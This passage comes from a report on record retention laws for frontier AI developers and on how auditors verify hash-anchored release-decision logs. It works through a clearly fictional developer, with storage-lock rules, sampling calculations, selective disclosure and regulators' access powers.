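The Code warns that relevant information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, and gives this as a reason to document it in advance. The same reasoning applies to release decisions, particularly refusals, which a company has little commercial reason to record well. Signatories must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later.

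### US state laws

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in it.

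SB 53 therefore requires a company to describe its process for making release decisions, but not to keep a record of each decision. Its retention rule covers only information redacted from published documents. A developer may remove trade secrets and certain other sensitive information from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The act does not say when this period starts. The obvious choice is the date of publication, in which case the period would end on 15 June 2033 for a report that the fictional developer published with its general release.

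#### New York's replaced text

Many summaries of New York's RAISE Act describe a version that the state has since repealed. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

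The repealed version had a much stronger retention rule. Developers had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety and security protocol, with all revisions, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years (*Guide to the RAISE Act*). The 2025 bill set the same period for test records, which had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. These records would have been more useful to an auditor than the protocol, because they would have shown what the developer knew about a particular model.

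The amended RAISE Act follows California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a law centered on transparency, which requires developers to review their frontier AI framework at least once a year. The law's statement of legislative intent repeats a sentence from California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) almost word for word. New York's retention duty is therefore probably closer to California's five years for redacted information than to the old rule of deployment plus five years. Developers can't rely on the old rule as current law, but it remains a sensible standard for a company's own policy because it preserves records while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

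#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The audits give developers a reason to keep decision records, regardless of what the law requires them to archive. An auditor reviewing 2028 in 2029 will need the records of a March approval and an April refusal as much as the record of a June launch.

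### Banks and model risk

Banks have documented their models for much longer than AI laws have existed. From 2011, US supervisors relied on guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to document a model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, and to keep an inventory that included recently retired models. The guidance did not specify how many years banks had to keep these records.

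In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new interagency guidance that excludes generative AI. The guidance therefore sets no retention period for records of a bank's decision to use a chatbot, although it still covers conventional models, such as those that score loan applicants. As supervisory guidance, it does not bind banks as a regulation would. A bank that wants a standard for generative AI could extend its existing practice to cover it, and its other record-keeping duties still apply.

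### The periods for the fictional model

The table assumes that every rule applies to the fictional developer, including New York's repealed one. It also assumes that the July update caused a serious incident on 8 July 2028 and that the developer wrote its final report on 20 September. None of these rules requires write-once storage or an anchor.

| Rule | What the developer keeps | Start and length | Earliest deletion |
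|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality documentation | Ten years from general release | 15 June 2038 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Log entry for the July update | Six months from the entry | 6 January 2029 |
| Code, main safety documentation | Descriptions of tests and safety measures | Ten years from general release | 15 June 2038 |
| Code, incidents | Final incident report | Five years from the later of incident and report | 20 September 2033 |
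| California SB 53 | Unredacted parts of the June report | Five years, probably from publication | 15 June 2033 |
| New York, repealed 2025 text | Safety protocol and test records | Five years after deployment ends | 30 June 2035 |

The ten-year dates are counted from the general release, but the period under Article 18 may start earlier. The Act defines placing a system on the market as first making it available in the EU, which could include the preview of 12 May 2028. Putting a system into service can include the provider's own use in the EU, so staff use from 2 March might also count. The developer should have the documentation ready by the earliest of these dates and count the ten years from the latest.

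A substantial modification could also restart the ten-year period, because EU product law can treat a substantially modified product as a new one. For the July update, the period would then end on 6 July 2038, three weeks later than for the original release.

Because the ten-year period runs from release, a developer could delete a model's original quality documentation while people were still using the model. If the fictional model stayed in use until 2040, the period would still end on 15 June 2038, whereas deployment plus five years would protect the documentation until 2045. The ten-year rule protects the documents for longer if the developer withdraws the model less than five years after release, as in the fictional case, where the developer withdrew it after two.

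### Setting one storage lock

All these periods are minimums, so the developer can satisfy every rule by keeping each record until the latest date that applies to it. For the fictional decision records, that date is 15 June 2038. But when the developer wrote the first record on 2 March 2028, it did not know whether it would ever release the model.

A lock that can be extended but not shortened should therefore start fairly short. The developer could follow three rules:

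1. When it writes a record, it locks the record for six years.
2. When it releases the model to the public, it extends the locks on all the model's records to at least ten years from that day.
3. Once a year, if anyone is still using the model, it extends any lock with less than six years left to six years from that day.

The sixth year covers the time between checks. If the developer withdraws the model the day before the next check, almost a year after the last extension, the lock still has just over five years to run. The table shows how the rules would apply to the April refusal.

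| Date | Event | Lock on the April record ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2028 | The panel refuses public release | 20 April 2034 |
| 15 June 2028 | General release | 15 June 2038 |
| 15 June 2029 | Yearly check: still in use | 15 June 2038 |
| 15 June 2030 | Yearly check: still in use | 15 June 2038 |
| 30 June 2030 | Model withdrawn | 15 June 2038 |

If the model had stayed in use, the yearly check on 15 June 2033 would have been the first to move the date, to 15 June 2039. If the developer had never released the model and had ended staff use in 2028, the April record could have been erased from April 2034. Erasing it then would avoid keeping the panel members' names for an extra four years without a legal reason.

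If staff forget a yearly check, the next one will correct the date, and they have years to notice before a lock expires. The second rule needs a stricter control because it depends on a single event. The release gate could enforce it by keeping public access closed until the storage system confirms the new dates on all of the model's records.

The lock must also cover the files that a record depends on. The April record cites the stored test answers by their hash, but an auditor who wants to repeat the grading needs the answers themselves. Anchor receipts need the same protection, because without its receipt a record may no longer be provably unchanged. Operating logs should have a shorter lock, because they may contain large amounts of personal data that nobody needs for ten years.

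After 15 June 2038, the developer should review the records instead of keeping them by default. It may still need some for a lawsuit, but it will need grounds to keep the personal data in the others. When it deletes the oldest records, it should keep their hashes, because an auditor needs the last deleted record's hash to check the rest of the chain.

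## How auditors and regulators check the records

Suppose an auditor visits the fictional developer in March 2031 to check its statement that it approved every release in 2028. Since 2 March 2028 the developer has sent its regulator the length and latest hash of its log every day at 18:00. Its infrastructure team has kept the list of which version the servers offered to which users.

### Fixing the claim

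The claim "We approved every release" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify what counts as a release, whose approval counts, or when the approval had to exist. An auditor who settled these points after reading the log could choose definitions that the log happens to satisfy.

Zhao and colleagues, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose settling them beforehand. They borrow the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than financial statements. Before accepting such work, an auditor asks whether suitable criteria exist for judging the claim and whether the evidence can be obtained. In the fictional audit, the two sides could agree on the following.

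| Element | What the auditor and developer agree |
|---|---|
| Policy | The approval rule in force throughout 2028: before users receive a version, the log must hold a panel approval that names the version and those users |
| Events and period | Every change in the version that any group of users received, from 1 January to 31 December 2028 |
| Records and writers | Decision log (release panel); serving log (infrastructure team); daily anchors (regulator's copy) |
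| Contradicted if | One change had no such approval |
| Supported if | The serving log captured every change, and each had an approval |
| Undecidable if | Neither of the above applies |

The agreed claim is narrower than the developer's statement and does not cover refusals or waivers, which need separate claims. Similarly, in an example by Zhao and colleagues, a firm states that "a person approves every external email", but the checkable version covers only emails with attachments, sent by one AI agent in one month, under version 3 of one policy. An audit report should therefore print the agreed claim beside the verdict, so that nobody applies the verdict to the broader statement.

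### Checking the log and its storage

The auditor gets the log from the developer and the anchors directly from the regulator. If the developer supplied both, it could rewrite the log and supply new anchors to match. The developer can pass on a signed receipt from a timestamp authority, as long as the auditor gets the authority's public key from another source.

The log now has seven records, because the developer added the withdrawal in 2030. The auditor recomputes all seven hashes and compares the sixth with the anchor of 31 December 2028. That anchor should contain a length of 6 and the hash h₆.

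If they differ, the auditor first rules out a formatting error and then uses the older anchors to find the alteration. Suppose the anchors match up to 19 April, when the log had one record, but all fail from 20 April onwards. The April refusal is then the first altered record. With only a single anchor from December, the auditor could tell only that something had changed.

Next, the auditor checks the mode and end date of each record's storage lock, along with any legal hold and any other versions of the file. The lock on the April record should run until 15 June 2038. The auditor should read these settings through a read-only account instead of accepting screenshots.

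Current settings do not show what protection a record had in the past. Someone could have kept the April record in governance mode, which lets staff with a special permission delete it, and switched it to compliance mode in 2030, before the audit. The auditor also needs the storage service's own history of settings changes. Cloud services may keep that history for only a limited time, so the developer should save it with the records.

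A record's hash can match even if its lock was weak. If the April record had no lock for two years but still matches its anchor, its text is intact. The auditor should report the missing lock as a weakness in the controls, without suggesting that anyone altered the record.

### Tracing changes and records in both directions

The auditor looks for an approval for each of the five changes in the serving log. An approval counts only if it lists the users concerned and the hashes of the weights, safety filter and system prompt that the servers loaded. The changes of 2 March, 12 May and 15 June have approvals. The rollback of 9 July restored the version that the panel had approved on 15 June. No record names the version that users received on 6 July.

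The auditor then works from the records back to the serving log. Each approval should lead to a change in access, unless the developer postponed the launch. The April refusal has no matching change, but the auditor can test whether the developer obeyed it by checking that the serving log shows no public access between 20 April and 15 June.

The order of events is harder to establish. Three of the approvals have the same date as the launches they allowed, and an anchor made at 18:00 cannot show whether the approval or the launch came first. Even without the July update, the auditor might have been unable to support the claim unless a release gate had blocked each launch until an outside receipt arrived.

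### Reading records against their evidence

Matching hashes and dates do not show that a decision followed the rules, so the auditor also has to read the records. The 15 June approval is a good place to start because the model had failed the harmful-request test in April and the developer had since waived a test.

Under release policy 2.1, a run of 2,000 prompts passes if it has at most 12 harmful answers, because with 13 the upper confidence limit exceeds 1%. The June approval must therefore cite either a later run with 12 or fewer or a waiver that covers public release. If the May waiver covers only the preview, it cannot justify the general release a month later.

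Suppose the June record cites a run with exactly 12 harmful answers. The auditor hashes the stored answers to confirm that they are the ones the panel cited, compares the count with the test platform's log, and looks for runs that the record omits. The auditor then checks the grading, because one harmful answer that the automatic grader missed would turn the pass into a failure.

The auditor should also interview people who disagreed with the decision. A dissenting panel member may know of a test or proposal that never reached the log, and can say whether the written summary is fair.

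### Reaching a verdict

The July update contradicts the claim. The serving log shows that the public received a new version on 6 July. The regulator's anchors show that the release-decision log held the same five records from 15 June to 8 July, and none of them approves that version.

This conclusion depends on the wording of the approval rule. If the rule had accepted approval in any form, the chair might have approved the update by text message, and the missing record would not rule that out. Zhao and colleagues allow an auditor to infer a violation from a missing item only when the record that should contain it is complete for the relevant period. Here the rule requires an approval in the log itself, and the anchors establish what the log contained.

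The developer might reply that the chair clicked "confirm" in the deployment tool on 6 July. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI agent's own interface logged a person's confirmation before an email went out. The firm's policy required a separate authorisation server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, but the server had issued none. The email therefore broke the policy, whatever the person had intended. Similarly, a click in the deployment tool does not satisfy a rule that requires a panel approval in the log, though it may help explain what went wrong.

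An auditor could reach different verdicts on other claims about the same year.

| Claim about 2028 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the six records after the developer anchored them | Supported | The lengths and hashes match the regulator's copies |
| Every version had a recorded approval before users received it | Contradicted | The update of 6 July had none |
| The April record lists every run of its test on the company's test platform | Supported | The platform's log shows the same three runs, and the panel could not edit it |
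| The developer recorded every refusal | Undecidable | A refusal need not have left any independent record |

The last verdict follows from the proof about omissions described earlier and is not an accusation. The report should name the evidence that would have settled the question, such as a list of proposals the regulator received before each panel meeting.

It would be a mistake to treat a lost record as proof of an unapproved release, or to ignore the loss. Suppose the infrastructure team had lost the serving log for two weeks in September 2028. The July update would still disprove the claim, because one exception is enough. Without that update, the auditor could not determine whether the claim was true, and would report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

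Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on real audits. Their case uses invented records, and they suggest that a proper test would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the evidence and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. The rules for verdicts carry over to release decisions, but nobody knows how reliably auditors would apply them.

### Sampling and full checks

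When there are too many events to check, an auditor can draw a random sample. If a share p of the events has no record, the chance that a random sample of n events contains none of the missing ones is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of events had no record, the chance that a random sample of 59 would all have one is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if all 59 sampled events have records, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all events lack one. A sample of 58 is just too small. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a sample of 299, all with records. If one sampled event has no record, the auditor needs a sample of 93 to stay below 5%.

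The auditor must draw the sample from a list independent of the decision log, such as the serving log, because every event in the decision log has a record by definition. The developer should not choose the events or learn beforehand which ones the auditor will pick.

Release decisions are usually too few to need sampling. The fictional case has only five changes, and an auditor who picked three at random would have a 40% chance of missing the July update. Checking all five takes little longer. Even when a developer makes 4,000 automatic changes a year, software can match all of them to their records by hash. The auditor needs sampling mainly for work that requires judgment, such as reading the reasons for an exemption.

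Even if all 59 changes sampled from those 4,000 had records, almost 200 others could still lack them, possibly including a public launch. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss sampling, and under their rules a sample could never support a claim about every event, since an exception might lie outside it. An auditor who samples should report the upper limit on missing records and the confidence level instead of "supported".

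In the June test, such a limit would be too loose to confirm the result. If the auditor read 299 of the 1,988 answers that the grader marked harmless and found no mistakes, there could still be as many as 19 harmful answers among the rest, and a single one would reverse the result. To rule this out, the auditor would have to read all 1,988. The alternative is to have a second grader pick out the doubtful answers and accept some remaining risk.

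### What financial examiners ask for

US securities regulators have examined electronic records for decades but seldom ask for the write-once copy unless they suspect alteration. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), brokers usually answer requests from their everyday business systems, where records are easier to search. Fidelity, a large broker, told the SEC that examiners ask for customised extracts from those systems.

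That is sensible for a broker with millions of transactions, but if nobody opens the locked copy for years, a missing file or a faulty lock can go unnoticed until an investigation needs the copy. Release decisions may produce only a few dozen records, so an auditor should compare every working record with its locked copy each year.

#### Files that an examiner can use

The SEC requires brokers' systems to be able to produce records both in a form that a person can read and in an electronic format that common software can open. A commenter argued that either should be enough. The SEC kept both because a huge spreadsheet printed on paper is hard to search, while an examiner who wants to read one policy manual may prefer the plain document. Brokers must also supply whatever an examiner needs to find a record, such as an index.

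An auditor of an anchored log also needs the exact bytes that the developer hashed. A PDF of the April refusal may be readable, but its hash will not match the anchor. The developer should hand over the readable copy, the original bytes, the formatting rules and the anchor receipts together.

#### People who promise access

A broker must also name a senior executive or an unaffiliated outside party who promises to give regulators access to its electronic records. This person agrees to supply the information regulators need to download the records, and to take reasonable steps to download them if the firm fails to. An executive may appoint up to two employees as stand-ins and up to three technical specialists, but remains responsible.

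The SEC had planned to drop its requirement that brokers give an outside party access to their records, after firms complained that this access exposed them to data leaks. NCC Group, a security company, objected that an outside party gives regulators a way to reach the records when a broker does not cooperate. The SEC decided to let brokers choose whether to use an outside party.

The argument for an outsider is stronger for AI developers, because regulators may need release records precisely when the executives who made the decisions are under suspicion. The security objection is also weaker, since the developer can share the decision records with the outsider without sharing the model's weights.

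The storage contract can also put records at risk. FINRA warned the SEC that some brokers' contracts allowed the storage company to delete their records, typically when the broker stopped paying. The SEC said that such clauses are inconsistent with its rule, as are clauses that let the company withhold records for non-payment. An AI developer that ran out of money could lose its records the same way, because even a compliance-mode lock ends when the account is closed. Its contract should require the provider to transfer the records to a named custodian before closing the account.

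### Legal powers to see the records

A developer can refuse a curious outsider. Illinois, the EU and New York have each given someone a stronger position, in quite different ways.

#### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

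The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. As in California, the framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and the developer must follow the framework. An auditor can hardly check whether it did without seeing records of actual decisions, though the act does not require a decision log. If the fictional developer's framework required panel approval for every release, the July update would deviate from it.

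Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but one can remain because the developer selects the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

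The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. A strict developer might object even to an auditor writing down a hash. The auditor and developer should therefore agree beforehand that the auditor may take away hashes, lengths and test results. An auditor who brings the regulator's anchors can compare the records with them on site and take away only the result.

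The report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the audit report. "Substantially complied" is a looser standard than "every release had an approval", so an auditor could conclude that the fictional developer substantially complied in 2028 and still report the July update as a material deviation.

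The act's text is clear that the state receives only a redacted copy of the report, although summaries of the act disagree on this. The developer keeps the unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either later asks for access to the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the same interpretation.

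The confusion may come from a separate clause that exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests. That clause does not require the developer to send the state an unredacted report.

The Illinois General Assembly also gave the state ways to get evidence without going through the auditor. Developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Employees who work on the relevant risks may report violations without retaliation, and their reports might be the only evidence of a refusal that nobody recorded. Only the attorney general can sue, on grounds that include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

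#### The EU's information requests

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the technical documentation that the AI Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance. A decision record could count as other information if it bore on a legal duty. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*.

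Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). If the fictional developer sent the Commission an April record altered to read "approved", the regulator could use its anchor to detect the change, and the developer could be fined for the answer itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these requests as the first of three powers that the AI Office can use in escalating order.

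If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. The Commission may ask for access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and its access can match or exceed that of the provider's employees. An expert with that access could hash the weights in use and compare the results with the hashes in the latest approval.

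When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts they have had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

The Commission may require a provider to stop logging the Commission's access to the model, so that the provider cannot see what is being tested. This leaves a gap in the access log. The provider should anchor a short entry giving the date and reference of the Commission's order, without describing the tests, so that a later auditor can tell the gap from a deletion. The release log should keep running, since it does not record what the Commission does with the model.

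#### New York's new office

New York's amended RAISE Act puts a new office in charge of implementing the law. The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, according to the New York State Senate. Morrison Foerster reports that the office will also oversee enforcement and set up two reporting channels, including one for critical safety incidents.

The office can make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If that authority extends to the form of records, the office could require developers to file daily anchors with it. This would cost the state almost nothing and would not require it to receive any confidential documents. Otherwise, the office could invite developers to file them.

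### Showing part of a record

An auditor may need to confirm, without learning the name of a vetted customer or the text of a dangerous test prompt, that the panel refused the release. The developer could black out those parts, but this would change the file's hash, so it would no longer match the anchor.

The developer can disclose one field of a record without revealing the others if it prepares the record before anchoring it. It hashes every field separately, together with its own long random number, and puts the list of field labels and hashes into the log. The April record has 17 fields, so the hashes take up 544 bytes. To disclose the result, the developer gives the auditor that field's text and random number, along with the full list. The auditor hashes the text and number together, finds the match in the list and checks the list against the anchor. The contents of the other 16 fields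 stay secret, although their labels are visible.

A developer could mislead an auditor by disclosing records selectively. For example, it might show a vote from 12 May but hide a waiver from the day before. The auditor should therefore see the date, type and field labels of every record, and then choose which fields to open. If the developer withholds a field labelled "Dissent", the auditor at least knows to ask about it.

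A similar technique could work for Illinois's redacted audit reports. The developer could include in the redacted copy a hash of the full report combined with a long, secret random number. If the attorney general later obtained the full report in a lawsuit, the hash would show whether it was the version the auditor had signed. The random number would stop readers from using the hash to check guesses at a blacked-out name.

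The European Commission also limits disclosure when a provider faces a fine. It normally lets named outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted case file, but they may not share its contents with their client. A regulator could use the same arrangement for release records, so that an expert could check the full record of the April vote without any panel member's name becoming public.

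### Custody of anchors and tools

Different auditors may examine the same log over ten years, and under Illinois's rules a developer can forbid them to keep copies, so no auditor should be the only holder of the anchors. The regulator should keep the full series of anchors and give it directly to each new auditor. A public copy protects against errors by the regulator or pressure on it.

The auditor should also bring the verification software. A tool supplied by the developer could print "all records valid" whatever the log contained, and nobody would notice if that was the result they wanted. Before relying on any tool, the auditor can copy the log, change "refused" to "approved" in the copy and confirm that the tool reports a mismatch at record 2. The auditor should then delete the last record from another copy and check that the tool reports the shorter length.

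The verification tool must still run when someone needs it, perhaps in 2038. Zhao and colleagues published a script for one of their examples with every software component fixed to a particular version, and it reproduced the full output byte for byte. The regulator should fix the versions of the tool's components in the same way and store them beside the anchors, along with the tool's source code and a small sample log with known results. It should run the tool on the sample log once a year. If the tool stops working, someone can write a replacement while people who understand the format are still available, and test it on the sample log.
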